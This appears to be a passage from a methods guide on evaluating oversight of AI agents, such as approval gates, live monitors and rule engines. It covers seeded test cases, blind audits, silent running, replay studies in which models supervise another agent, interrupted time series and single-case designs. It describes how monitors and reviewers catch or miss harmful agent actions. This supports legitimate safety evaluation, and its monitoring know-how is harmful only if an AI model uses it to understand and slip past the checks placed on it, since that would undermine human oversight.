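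The team shouldn't use results like these to rank its engineers. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when the results have consequences for the person. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which they use, raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 takes nearly four times as many tests, or almost 400 per person. The figures could be quite different for engineers because they depend on how much the people tested differ, but 40 cases shared among twelve people would be far too few in any setting.

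The choice of cases matters as much as their number. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 8 per cent of the silent defects in one task and 75 per cent in another. A team that happens to plant easier cases after changing its gate could therefore see a large improvement that the gate did not cause. Randomly assigning cases from the same bank to each period reduces this risk. *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* similarly recommends using a large library of representative threats and allowing for how hard each is to see.

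Reviewers can also learn to recognise planted cases. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* checked more thoroughly in the second round because the first round's results suggested "there might be a trap". If engineers notice that every planted proposal mentions a customer table that doesn't exist, they can catch all of them and still miss real errors. The team can check for this by comparing catch rates for new and reused cases. A higher rate for reused cases suggests that engineers remember them. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least 10 per cent of its images every year.

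Planting cases can also improve how people review real ones, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely encounter. Airports want this benefit, but it can confound an evaluation. The team should therefore plant cases at the same rate before and after it changes its gate, and expect reviewers to become somewhat less attentive if it later stops planting them.

### Blind audits

Seeded cases measure how reviewers handle errors that somebody thought to plant. To find other kinds of error, the team can audit a random sample of real actions, including those the gate allowed and those it blocked. The sample should come from the agents' own records of attempted actions, because the gate's log would omit any action that bypassed the gate.

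An auditor judges whether each action should have gone ahead, using only the information that was available when the agent proposed it. The auditor doesn't see the gate's decision, because people who know that a colleague blocked an action tend to look for a reason why it was blocked. The auditor doesn't see later consequences either, because only allowed actions have any, so seeing them would reveal the decision.

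Suppose the gate allows 2,000 actions and blocks 100. Auditors examine all 100 blocked actions and a random 100 of the allowed ones. They judge 60 of the blocked actions and 3 of the allowed ones to be harmful. At that rate, about 60 of the 2,000 allowed actions would be harmful, so the gate seems to have stopped about half of the 120 harmful actions. It also blocked 40 harmless ones. If the team had audited only the blocked actions, it would have learned that most of them were harmful, but not how many harmful actions the gate had missed.

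That estimate of one half is very imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for 3 in 100 is about 1.0 to 8.5 per cent, so the gate may have allowed from about 20 to 170 harmful actions. It may therefore have stopped between a quarter and three-quarters of all harmful actions.

Audits are even weaker at detecting rare disasters. If one allowed action in 1,000 is catastrophic, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10 per cent chance of including a catastrophic action. Even if the sample contains none, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3 per cent. The team can improve its chances by examining a larger share of the actions that touch the production database, then weighting the results to reflect those actions' share of the total. This helps only with risks the team can recognise in advance.

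### Silent running and replay

A team can test an automatic rule engine or monitor without letting it affect anyone. In silent running, the mechanism judges each live action and records what it would have done, but it blocks nothing and operators never see its verdicts. (A sensible team would still let it stop the few actions that could be ruinous, and count those separately.)

Suppose agents take 1,600 actions in four weeks, and 12 of those actions each cause one incident. The engine would have blocked 80 actions, including 9 of those 12. It would therefore have interrupted 71 other actions and prevented at most 9 incidents. It might have prevented fewer, because a blocked agent may do the same damage another way.

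Replay can show what the agent does after the mechanism's decision. The team restores a copy of the system to its state just before an action, applies the decision and lets the agent continue. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this method to test whether one AI model can correct another's mistakes. Its agents issue refunds, cancel orders, send emails and adjust stock in the simulated back office of an online retailer.

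Canale and Soulis replace one action in a recorded run and have the same agent continue from there five times. They then restore the same state, repeat the original action and have the agent continue five more times. The second set works like a placebo, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a fresh attempt without any correction. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

In one run, most of the models under test rewrote an email. The agent then succeeded in all five attempts, compared with one in five after the original email, so the score was +80 percentage points. Another model changed a refund, and the agent then failed all five times, compared with three successes in five after the original refund. Without the placebo, which repeats the original action, this correction would have looked useless rather than harmful. The placebo also keeps corrections from getting credit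 for successes that would have happened anyway. When the researchers repeated original actions at random steps of failed runs, the agent went on to succeed 27.7 per cent of the time.

In a second experiment, models supervised an agent live. Before each irreversible action, a supervisor could intervene by replacing the action, but only once per run. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure, but the supervisors did not know which. All five supervisors intervened in at least 59 of those 62 runs, but this raised the agent's success rate by only 31 to 46 percentage points. A team that counted interventions would have concluded that the supervisors dealt with nearly every failure. The supervisors also intervened in 1 to 8 of the 25 runs that were going to succeed, though this did little harm.

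A monitor that can explain failures after they happen may not be good at preventing them. The model GPT-6.1 Sol raised success on the failing runs by 45.2 points when it saw each complete run and knew the run had failed, but by only 30.6 points when it supervised live. As a live supervisor, it often intervened early by making the agent read another document, but the agent could still make the same mistake afterward. The other three models that did both tasks showed no clear difference, so the gap may be specific to this model. The result is still a good reason to test monitors on partly finished runs, including some that go on to succeed.

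A real deployment is much harder to restore than a simulated shop because a customer may already have replied to the agent's email, or a colleague may have changed the same file. Canale and Soulis also selected failures that the agent repeated reliably, so their scores are weak evidence about occasional mistakes.

Silent running and replay both leave out how people respond to an oversight mechanism. They use work that operators chose to delegate without the mechanism, so at best they estimate the mechanism's direct effect at the old workload. They miss any extra delegation it would encourage, and they can't measure how well people would use a monitor's warnings.

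Joint Activity Testing addresses this last gap by studying people and an AI system together on cases where the system performs well, moderately and poorly. Its developers describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). In one study, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed 10 past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient, with and without an AI prediction of whether the patient would need emergency attention.

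Participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53 to 67 per cent better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96 to 120 per cent worse with the most misleading ones. A fall of 100 per cent would mean they could no longer tell the two apart, and a larger fall means they were more worried about patients who were not emergencies than about those who were. An average can hide such a fall. If predictions improved performance by 60 per cent in nine cases out of ten and worsened it by 108 per cent in the tenth, the average would still be a gain of about 43 per cent.

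A similar test for the twelve engineers would show them proposals with a monitor's verdict attached, make some of the verdicts deliberately wrong, and record the engineers' decisions. The developers acknowledge that such testing is slow and expensive and needs considerable expertise. It also happens before deployment, so it cannot show whether, over several months, engineers would learn when to distrust the monitor or would stop checking its verdicts.

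## Using an interrupted time series

A company can record its chosen outcome measure every week and study how it changes over time as well as its average. An *interrupted time series* is a set of repeated measurements taken before and after an intervention. Analysts compare the later measurements with a projection of the earlier trend, which estimates what would have happened without the intervention. A simple before-and-after comparison also relies on a projection, which is that the outcome would have stayed the same.

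### The segmented regression

The usual analysis fits one straight line to the weeks before the intervention and another to the weeks after it:

$$Y_t = b_0 + b_1 t + b_2 D_t + b_3 (t - T_0) D_t + e_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is the outcome in week $t$, such as incidents per 1,000 agent actions. $T_0$ is the last week before the mechanism starts, and $D_t$ is 0 up to that week and 1 afterwards. The coefficient $b_0$ is the level at the start of the series, and $b_1$ is the weekly change before the mechanism starts. The jump or drop when it starts is $b_2$, and the change in slope is $b_3$, so the slope afterwards is $b_1 + b_3$. The error $e_t$ is the part of the outcome that the lines don't explain.

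After $k$ weeks, the estimated effect is $b_2 + b_3 k$. If the projection is right, this is the total effect in that week.

Wagner, Soumerai and colleagues (2002) give an unusually clean example in *Segmented regression analysis of interrupted time series studies in medication use research*. In September 1981 New Hampshire's Medicaid programme, which pays for health care for people on low incomes, stopped paying for more than three prescriptions per patient per month. Among 860 patients who regularly took several medicines, the average had been steady at about five prescriptions a month. It immediately dropped by 2.6, and there was no significant trend before or after the drop. Six months later the average was 46 per cent below the level projected from the earlier trend. It is hard to think of anything other than the cap that could have halved prescriptions in that month.

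Some analysts write the last term as $b_3 t D_t$. This fits the same two lines, but $b_2$ then measures the gap between them at week 0, long before the mechanism started. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) originally printed this version in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, and Lopez Bernal and colleagues corrected it in 2020. If the incident rate is flat at 16 for twelve weeks and then falls by 0.5 a week, there is no sudden change, but the uncorrected version gives $b_2 = +6$, which looks like an immediate increase of six incidents. Wang, Nonzee and colleagues (2025) show in *Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses* that both versions give the same immediate effect if the analyst calculates it at the date the mechanism started.

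### Three cases where the mechanism does nothing

Suppose a company switches on a monitor after week 12 of a 24-week series. A software fault stops it from ever flagging anything, and nobody changes their behaviour because of it, so its true effect is zero. We ignore random variation for now.

In the first case, incidents per 1,000 actions follow $20 - 0.5t$ throughout, perhaps because the agents' instructions are steadily improving. The average is 16.75 over the first twelve weeks and 10.75 over the last twelve, so someone comparing the two averages would conclude that the monitor prevented 6 incidents per 1,000 actions. The regression correctly gives $b_1 = -0.5$ and $b_2 = b_3 = 0$.

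In the second case, the rate is flat at 16 until week 12. In week 13 operators start a training course booked months earlier, and the rate then falls by 0.5 a week as they learn. The regression gives $b_3 = -0.5$, so by week 24 the monitor seems to prevent 6 incidents per 1,000 actions. The slope did change in week 13, but the company can't tell from the regression whether the monitor or the course changed it. More data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

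In the third case, the rate follows $10 + 10(0.85^t)$, falling quickly at first and then levelling off near 10. People learning a new tool could plausibly produce this shape, and learning slowed in the same way in the robotic-hand study by Koczy and colleagues. A straight line fitted to the first twelve weeks falls by 0.62 a week and projects a rate of about 3.2 in week 24. The true rate that week is 10.2, so the monitor, which has no effect, appears to cause a great deal of harm.

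| Case | Change in average | Regression's estimate for week 24 | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Learning starts in week 13 | −3.25 | −6 | 0 |
| Decline levels off | −3.5 | +6.9 | 0 |

So the regression beats the simple comparison in the first case and does worse in the other two.

The company would probably not spot the bend in the third case by looking at a chart. Over the first twelve weeks, the curve is never much more than one incident away from the straight line, while chance alone typically moves the weekly count by three or four if agents take 1,000 actions a week. Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, which assumes a constant percentage fall, helps only a little, since it projects 6.5. The original straight line eventually proves wrong because it predicts fewer than zero incidents by week 30.

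An easy check is to rerun the analysis with a placebo date, as if the mechanism had started earlier, at a time when nothing happened. In the third case, a line through the first six weeks projects 7.9 for week 12, when the true rate is 11.4. An imaginary monitor introduced after week 6 would therefore seem to add 3.5 incidents, which should make the company distrust the real estimate.

*When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026) used 19 placebo dates to check its results on a policy of the Chinese social network Weibo. Comment volume was an estimated 61.7 per cent lower after the policy, but it had varied so much beforehand that the comparison with the placebo dates gave a p-value of 0.20.

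Analysts also need to decide in advance what kind of change to look for. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise choosing between a sudden, gradual or delayed change based on what is known about the intervention, because picking whichever fits the data best makes it easier to mistake noise for an effect. Few studies let readers check whether the choice was made in advance. *Discrepancies in reporting of study design and analysis methods* (Nguyen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2026) compared 44 published plans for interrupted time series with the eventual reports. In 45 per cent of pairs, the number of data points before or after the intervention had changed in a way that could have affected the results, and most of those reports gave no reason.

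### Noise, seasons and phase-in periods

Wagner and colleagues report a rule of thumb of at least 12 measurements on each side of the intervention, each based on at least 100 observations, but note that it does not come from power calculations. The worked cases satisfy the rule, with 12 weeks on each side and, say, 1,000 actions in each week. But with ordinary chance variation, the 95 per cent interval in the first case would be roughly ±6 incidents per 1,000 actions for the immediate change and ±12 for the effect in week 24. The projected rate in week 24 is only 8 per 1,000, so even a monitor that stopped every incident could fail to produce a statistically significant result for that week.

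The team of twelve engineers has one to three incidents a week, too few for this analysis to be useful. It might be able to analyze something more frequent instead, such as destructive commands in the database log. A longer baseline also helps, as long as the older weeks still resemble the recent ones. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026), a study of a rule engine called Governor, has a four-day baseline, which is too short to establish a trend.

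Those intervals also assume that each week's error is independent of the last. But one bad week often follows another because the same risky project is still going on, a pattern called *autocorrelation*. If the correlation between neighbouring weeks is 0.4, then 24 weeks contain about as much information about an average as 10 independent weeks would. Ignoring this makes the standard errors too small and chance changes look significant. The Durbin–Watson statistic tests for autocorrelation, with values near 2 indicating little correlation between neighbouring errors. Standard software can adjust for autocorrelation, but 24 weeks are too few to measure it well, since an estimate of 0.4 would have a standard error of about 0.2.

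Seasonal patterns can produce a false effect. If a company freezes deployments in late December and introduces its gate in early December, incidents will fall even if the gate does nothing. Wagner and colleagues say that adjusting for a yearly pattern usually takes at least 24 monthly measurements. Few companies have used the same agents for that long, so most will have to rely on a comparison team with the same calendar. Nguyen and colleagues found that in 82 per cent of pairs of plans and reports, at least one document did not say how the analysts handled seasonality. For autocorrelation, the figure was 77 per cent.

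Mechanisms often take a few weeks to come into full use. The analyst can leave out this phase-in period or fit a separate line to it, but should fix its dates beforehand. The date of the interruption can also be unclear. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studied an AI feature that the platform tested for about six months before its full launch. The researchers used the start of testing as the interruption, partly because they did not know how the feature had changed between testing and launch. The start of testing is a clear date, but any effect will be diluted while only some people have the feature.

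People may also react before an intervention starts. In New Hampshire, patients got an average of 6.2 prescriptions in the month before the limit took effect, apparently to stock up, and Wagner and colleagues left that month out of their analysis. Engineers might likewise rush risky deployments through in the week before a gate takes effect. Incidents would then be unusually common just before the gate and unusually rare just after it, even if the gate prevented none.

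Both tutorials suggest adding variables for other things that changed over time. This is sensible for a holiday or a model update, but adding the number of tasks operators delegated would risk overadjustment, because the gate may have changed that number.

### Oversight that follows a bad spell

Companies often add a gate just after an unusually bad spell, so regression to the mean is a problem for time series as well as for simple comparisons.

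The classic example is a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut. In 1955 the state had 324 traffic deaths, and that December its governor, Abraham Ribicoff, announced that speeding drivers would lose their licences. In 1956 there were 284 deaths, and Ribicoff credited the crackdown with saving 40 lives. Campbell and Ross (1968), in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*, put those two years into a longer series. Deaths had risen sharply in 1955 to an unusually high level, which probably prompted the crackdown. They were likely to fall somewhat in 1956 even without it. Two years with the same underlying risk could also easily differ by 25 deaths, so a difference of 40 is not very surprising.

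Deaths kept falling in later years, and Connecticut did somewhat better than neighbouring states. Campbell and Ross found no clear proof that the crackdown was the reason, but they did not conclude that it had failed. They also found signs of adaptation. More drivers were arrested for driving while their licences were suspended, and courts acquitted a larger share of people accused of speeding. The harsh rules had led drivers and judges to find ways around them, much as the engineers at Manji's startup did with their approval rule.

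Fitting a trend line can make the problem much worse. Suppose a company's incident rate is 12 per 1,000 actions every week except weeks 11 and 12, when bad luck raises it to 20. The company then adds a gate, which has no effect. Comparing the averages before and after shows a small false benefit, a fall from 13.3 to 12. But the two bad weeks tilt the baseline trend upwards, so the regression projects a rate of 23 in week 24, and the gate appears to have prevented 11 incidents per 1,000 actions that week.

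Dropping the two bad weeks would give the right answer here. Wagner and colleagues advise against removing extreme values that are probably due to chance, and suggest running the analysis with and without them if in doubt. Bad weeks that triggered the gate are a special case, since the baseline ends with them precisely because they were bad. The company should report both results and, if they differ as much as they do here, conclude that its baseline is too short.

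Self-driving cars raise the same difficulty. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared average risk in reported incidents in the six months before and after 17 events, including fatal crashes and new regulations. None of the changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. One of the larger falls followed a US government policy of September 2016, and the study labels it "Mitigation". But the six months before the policy included a fatal crash in May involving Tesla's Autopilot, which may have made the baseline risk unusually high.

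### When people may not use the mechanism

If a series stays flat after a new mechanism starts, the mechanism may be useless or people may not be using it. The best-known dispute over which explanation is right concerns surgical checklists, which surgical teams read aloud before, during and after an operation to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the incision site.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues introduced a surgical safety checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, 2009). The death rate fell from 1.5 per cent in the 3,733 operations before the change to 0.8 per cent in the 3,955 after it, and the complication rate fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent. In 2010 the Canadian province of Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly whether they used a checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan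 and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals there, in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist (*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, 2014). The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance, and the complication rate barely changed.

The Ontario result is compatible with a fall of about a fifth in the odds of death, but not with the fall of nearly half in the first study. In an accompanying editorial, *The Checklist Conundrum*, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that the Ontario hospitals had probably not really used their checklists. Their near-universal use was self-reported, and ticking the boxes is much easier than having the conversations they call for.

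This may well be right, but it doesn't make the larger estimate the right one for deciding whether to require checklists. Ontario's figure is closer to the effect of a mandate, given how hospitals actually respond to one, while the 2009 figure is for hospitals that volunteered to work with a research team. Neither study had a control group, and three months on each side is too short to show a trend, so some of the 2009 improvement may have come from the attention the hospitals received or from changes already under way.

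People can also blame any disappointing result on a company not implementing its gate properly. The company can make this explanation testable by deciding beforehand what proper use would look like, such as a minimum catch rate on seeded cases. If reviewers reach that rate and harmful incidents still don't fall, poor implementation is no longer a good excuse.

### What a control series adds

In the second worked case, a training course began in the same week as the monitor. *Running Studies in Your Organization*, a lesson for software practitioners, uses the example of mandatory code review to explain that other changes at the same time are the main threat, and recommends a comparison team whose policy stayed the same. If such a team took the course but had no monitor, its incident rate would also start falling by 0.5 a week in week 13. Subtracting its change in slope from the monitored team's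 would give an estimated monitor effect of zero. A comparison team with the same learning curve would also correct the third case, since both teams would level off together and neither would need to follow a straight line.

Wagner and colleagues describe how researchers evaluated New Hampshire's prescription limit using New Jersey as a control. The share of chronically ill patients living in nursing homes was rising in both states, but it rose faster in New Hampshire after the limit. Some patients had probably entered nursing homes because they became sicker without their medicines, or because the limit did not apply there. The researchers would have missed this if they had counted only prescriptions.

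If there is no comparison team, a company can instead track an outcome that the mechanism should not affect. When Medicaid stopped paying for certain ineffective drugs, researchers also tracked insulin, digoxin (a heart drug) and eye ointments. Use of these products stayed stable, so a general change in prescribing or record-keeping was unlikely to explain the fall in the ineffective drugs. A company evaluating a gate on its production database could track agents' mistakes in documentation. If these fall as much as database incidents, the agents have probably improved. If they don't fall, something other than the gate that affects only the database, such as the end of a risky migration, could still explain the drop in incidents.

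A known model-release date can go into the regression as a second change point, with its own jump and change in slope:

$$Y_t = b_0 + b_1 t + b_2 D_t + b_3 (t - T_0) D_t + b_4 M_t + b_5 (t - T_1) M_t + e_t$$

$M_t$ is 1 once agents run on the new model, and $T_1$ is the last week before that. If the gate starts in week 13 and the model changes in week 19, a drop in week 19 suggests an effect of the new model. If both happen in week 13, $D_t$ and $M_t$ are identical and no regression can separate their effects. The company should use the date on which its own agents switched, which may be weeks after the model's release. If practical, it can also wait two months after introducing a gate before updating the model.

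The intervention may change the control. Suppose a gate prevents 4 incidents per 1,000 actions. If engineers on the control team hear about it and become more careful, preventing 3 per 1,000 there, the gate's estimated effect is only 1. If engineers instead move risky jobs to the control team to avoid the gate, and that team's rate rises by 2, the estimate is 6. The intervention can also change a control outcome, for instance if reviewers tired by the gate pay less attention to documentation. A control team in another office, with different reviewers, is less likely to be affected, but also less likely to have had the same trend.

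### Time series on AI coding tools

Recent studies of coding tools show that these methods are useful and that a clean control is hard to find. The studies evaluate the tools rather than oversight of them, but evaluations of oversight face the same problems.

*From Conversation to Contribution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 608 open-source software projects before and after their first recorded chat with an AI assistant, leaving out the month of adoption as a transition period. On average, commits (saved sets of changes) fell from 19.2 to 7.7 a month, and the share that fixed bugs rose from 9.6 to 16.9 per cent. Both differences were highly significant, but segmented regressions showed no reliable immediate change or change in trend for either measure. Commits had been rising before adoption and tended to decline afterwards, perhaps because developers try an assistant during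 a busy spell that would have ended anyway. The differences in averages are therefore poor evidence that the assistants had an effect, though the regressions don't rule one out.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) used a control series to study the rollout of these agents at Microsoft. It projected the output of engineers who used one of two agents in the week of 5 January 2026 from the output of colleagues who never used either, drawing on 461 days of earlier data. Over the next 115 days, adopters merged 24.0 per cent more pull requests than projected (95 per cent interval 14.5 to 33.7). With a placebo date in October 2025, the same method gave −1.1 per cent, with an interval that comfortably included zero.

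This is much stronger than a before-and-after comparison, because holidays and company-wide changes affect both groups. As Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge, it does not account for events that affected only the adopters, who had chosen to adopt. An engineer starting a big project in January had a good reason to try an agent that week and would have merged more code anyway. The October placebo can't detect this, because the project had not started by then. Adoption may also have affected the control group. If the engineers without agents spent more time reviewing the adopters' extra code, they would have written less themselves, and the projection would be too low.

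The company that He and colleagues studied announced its target of doubling output to everyone on the same day. The researchers therefore did not try to separate the target's effect from that of other company-wide changes. Instead, they used the different dates on which developers took up AI, which works for estimating effects on the developers who adopted it. But automated reviewers arrived for everyone at about the same time, and after June 2025 they checked 82 per cent of pull requests, whether or not the author used AI. Any benefit from these reviewers raised output among both adopters and non-adopters, so comparing the two groups could not show it.

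He and colleagues also tested whether AI users gained more than other developers after each of three model releases. The estimates were +17, −1 and −22 per cent, none of them statistically significant. A placebo test using August 2025, which they treated as a month without a model launch, gave an estimate of +9 per cent. Even with 28 months of data and exact release dates, they could not tell what a new model had contributed. A company that gets a new model and a new gate in the same quarter will usually have less information than they had.

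## Switching oversight off and on in a single deployment

He and colleagues could not choose when new models came out, but a company can usually choose when its own gate starts and stops. If incidents fall every time the gate goes on and rise every time it goes off, an outside cause could explain the pattern only if it came and went on the same dates. A *single-case design* uses this logic in an experiment on one person, team or system. Researchers measure the case repeatedly while they introduce an intervention, withdraw it or stagger its start.

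Most of these designs come from psychology, special education and medicine. Researchers write A for a phase without the intervention and B for a phase with it. A company that adds a gate once and leaves it on has run an AB design. The What Works Clearinghouse (2022), which reviews education research for the US Department of Education, notes that most experts consider this design weak, because something else may have changed at the same time.

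### The designs and their minimum standards

The obvious remedy is to repeat the change. In an ABAB design, a team works without the gate, then with it, then repeats both phases. Professional guidelines ask for at least three demonstrations of an effect, which helps to rule out outside events as the cause, according to *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement* (2016). An ABAB design offers three demonstrations, one at each change of phase, whereas an AB design offers only one.

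In a *multiple-baseline design*, several teams start without the gate, get it on different dates and then keep it. Each introduction is a separate test of the gate's effect.

An *alternating design* switches oversight on and off quickly, for instance by turning a rule engine on one day and off the next. It suits automatic mechanisms whose effect starts and stops at once, but works less well for approval gates because engineers take longer to change their habits.

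A *changing-criterion design* sets a target for some behaviour and moves it in steps. Tanious and Onghena (2019), in *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research*, describe an early experiment that used money to get a heavy smoker to cut down in stages. An engineering team could set a target for the number of destructive database commands its agents run each week. If the count settles at 40, then 30, then 20, soon after each change of target, a steady trend is a poor explanation for the drop. It is even less plausible if the count rises again when the team temporarily moves the target back up to 30, which researchers call a mini-reversal.

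Version 5.0 of the clearinghouse's handbook gives minimum requirements for each design. A data point here is one measurement, such as one week's count.

| Design | Structure | Data points for the highest rating | Data points for the lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABAB | At least four phases | Six in the first A phase, five in each later phase | Three in each phase |
| Multiple baseline | At least three teams with different start dates | Six before and five after the start, in each team | Three before and three after |
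| Alternating | No more than two measurements in a row under the same condition, unless the order is fully random | Five with and five without the gate | Four with and four without |
| Changing-criterion | At least three changes of target | As for ABAB | As for ABAB |

These numbers are conventions. The What Works Clearinghouse requires six points in the first phase because a small group of experts thought it reasonable. The CEC Division for Research (2021), which represents special-education researchers, had already objected to an earlier version of the standards that asked for five points in each phase of a multiple-baseline study.

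Under an exception in the standards, three identical measurements count as a complete phase, on the reasoning that a fourth would add nothing. That makes sense for a child who cannot yet read any of the test words, but it could mislead a software team. A team that averages one incident every two weeks has about a 22 per cent chance of going three weeks without any, so three zeros are little help in predicting the fourth week.

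With weekly counts, an ABAB study needs at least 21 weeks to get the highest rating, and the agents' model may well change in that time. With daily counts, the study could finish in 21 days, but each phase may then be too short for anyone to adapt.

### Reading an ABAB result

Suppose a team audits a random sample of its agents' actions each week and counts the harmful ones. The average weekly count in each of the four phases could follow any of these patterns.

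| Pattern | A: gate off | B: gate on | A: gate off | B: gate on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full return | 12 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| No return | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Steady decline | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Partial return | 12 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Overshoot | 12 | 6 | 18 | 6 |

A full return is good evidence that the gate reduces harmful actions, but it doesn't show how. Engineers may be catching errors, or the delay may discourage them from giving agents risky jobs. An extra phase can help separate these explanations. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (Daza, 2026) describes a study of eight adults with severe disabilities in which a device played a favourite video clip whenever the person made a response. In a control phase, the clips played regardless of what the person did, which showed how much of the effect came from the clips alone. The equivalent for a gate is a phase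 in which agents wait as long as they would for approval, but nobody reviews anything.

If harmful actions stay at 6 after the gate is switched off, the gate may still have worked. Engineers may have learned from it which commands are dangerous and remembered this afterwards. There may also be *carryover*, an effect of one period's condition that persists into the next and then fades, such as a habit of writing small tasks that lasts a few more weeks. Or the first fall may have had a different cause, such as a better model that arrived in the same week. A steady decline through all four phases suggests an unrelated trend, although slow learning from the gate can produce the same numbers.

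The usual remedy for carryover is a *washout*, a period after each switch that is left out of the analysis. Daza cites a planned ABAB study of devices that warn factory workers about bad posture, in which measurement in the second A phase starts after a four-week wait. If harmful actions rise again during a long washout, the earlier pattern was carryover. If they don't, the cause could be lasting learning or an unrelated change, and waiting longer won't show which.

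Agents are easier to reset than people, because the team can restore an agent's earlier memory but can't erase what its engineers learned while the gate was on. An agent that saved notes about refusals will keep following them after the team switches the gate off, unless the team restores the copy of its memory from before the gate started.

Outcomes often return only partway to baseline when the case is also improving for other reasons. Tanious and Onghena reanalyse data on a 35-year-old woman with a brain injury, whose therapists scored how well she processed information during tasks. She averaged 30 per cent under standard therapy, 64 under a new method, 54 when standard therapy resumed and 86 when the new method returned. The average increase under the new method was about 33 points. Tanious and Onghena report it as 65 per cent, which is the sum of the two increases, 34 and 31 points,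 rather than their average. Even 33 points probably overstates the method's effect, because a steady recovery of 12 points per phase plus an effect of 22 points would give 30, 64, 54 and 88, very close to the observed averages.

The What Works Clearinghouse checks whether an outcome has returned far enough towards its original level by comparing every measurement in the first A phase with every measurement in the second. If the later measurement is better in more than 85 per cent of these pairs, the study cannot get the highest rating. The Clearinghouse's handbook describes this cut-off as "relatively arbitrary".

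The gate may have caused the problem that its removal exposes, so an overshoot can make the gate look more effective than it is. In the earlier delegation example, the gate prevented only one incident a week in total, but removing it added 6 a week while operators kept up their extra delegation. An ABAB study with short phases would measure the increase of 6. To measure the total effect, the team would have to leave the gate off until delegation had fallen back, which could take months. The loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues describe could also produce an overshoot, because engineers may be worse overseers at the start of the second A phase than they were in the first.

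Engineers who know the schedule can distort any of these patterns by saving risky deployments for the weeks without a gate. A log of task risk should reveal this, and the team can make it harder by announcing each switch only on the day.

### Staggered starts when learning lasts

A multiple-baseline design avoids the problem of lasting learning because no team has to return to its old state. Tanious and Onghena give the example of a pacemaker, which doctors can't remove just to see whether a patient's dizziness comes back. Chen and Liang (2026), in *Design-based effect sizes and their synthesis in randomized multiple-baseline experiments*, recommend the design for studying reading and writing for the same reason. Recognising a dangerous command also seems to be a skill that people keep once they learn it.

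Suppose four teams get the gate in weeks 7, 10, 13 and 16. If harmful actions fall in each team soon after its own start date and not before, one outside event can't explain all four falls. The teams still waiting for the gate also show what happens without it in the same weeks. If all four teams switch to a new model in week 10, the model should reduce harmful actions in all of them, including the two without a gate.

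Comparing teams with and without the gate in the same week is important because drawing the start dates at random does not remove a trend. Chen and Liang show that, with a steady trend, the average after the start minus the average before it equals half the number of sessions times the change per session, whatever the start date. The steady decline in the earlier time-series example produced a false benefit of 6 in this way. The same-week comparison cancels the trend, on average over the possible random draws.

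*Threats to Internal Validity in Multiple-Baseline Design Variations* (Slocum, Pinkelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that the comparison also relies on two assumptions that are in tension. The gate's effect must stay within the team that has the gate, while outside events must affect every team. A model update usually affects every team, but the end of one team's risky migration does not. If the migration ends in the week that team gets its gate, its effect will look like an effect of the gate.

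When one operator works in every repository, the first requirement fails. Suppose a lone engineer runs agents in four repositories, each with 10 harmful actions a week, and adds a gate to the first in week 7. The engineer responds to the gate by writing smaller tasks in all four repositories. Harmful actions drop to 6 a week in each and stay there when the other three get their gates. Anyone looking at these counts would conclude that some outside event in week 7 caused the fall and that the gate was useless, although it prevented 16 harmful actions a week across the four repositories.

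The four repositories also share the engineer's holidays, bad weeks and growing experience, so they are effectively one case. Agents that share a memory file can create the same problem, because a lesson saved in one repository then reaches the others. Staggering requires separate people and agent memories, and it is better if the teams don't review each other's work.

Researchers disagree about whether the teams have to run at the same time. The What Works Clearinghouse rejects studies whose cases do not overlap in time. Slocum and colleagues argue that studying cases one after another can be just as rigorous, because a different coincidence would have to explain each change. *Revisiting an Analysis of Threats to Internal Validity in Multiple Baseline Designs* (Slocum, Joslyn and colleagues, 2022), a later reply to five commentaries, reports that four of them endorsed the view that these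 designs are strong. For AI agents, though, running the teams at the same time seems well worth the trouble. Model updates are among the most likely rival explanations, and they tend to reach every team at once, which is when waiting teams are most informative.

### Randomisation tests

If the company draws its schedule at random, it can calculate how surprising the result would be if the gate did nothing. In a *randomisation test*, the analyst assumes that every measurement would have been the same under any schedule, then calculates the apparent effect for each schedule the company might have drawn. The p-value is the share of those schedules, including the real one, whose apparent effect is at least as large as the real one's.

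The number of possible schedules therefore limits how small the p-value can be. *Internet-Delivered Therapy for Parents With Health Anxiety by Proxy* is the plan for a psychological study in which each participant starts treatment after a randomly chosen baseline of 7 to 26 days. That gives 20 possible start dates, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value for one participant is 1/20, or 0.05. The p-value is that small only if the real start date gives the largest apparent effect of the 20.

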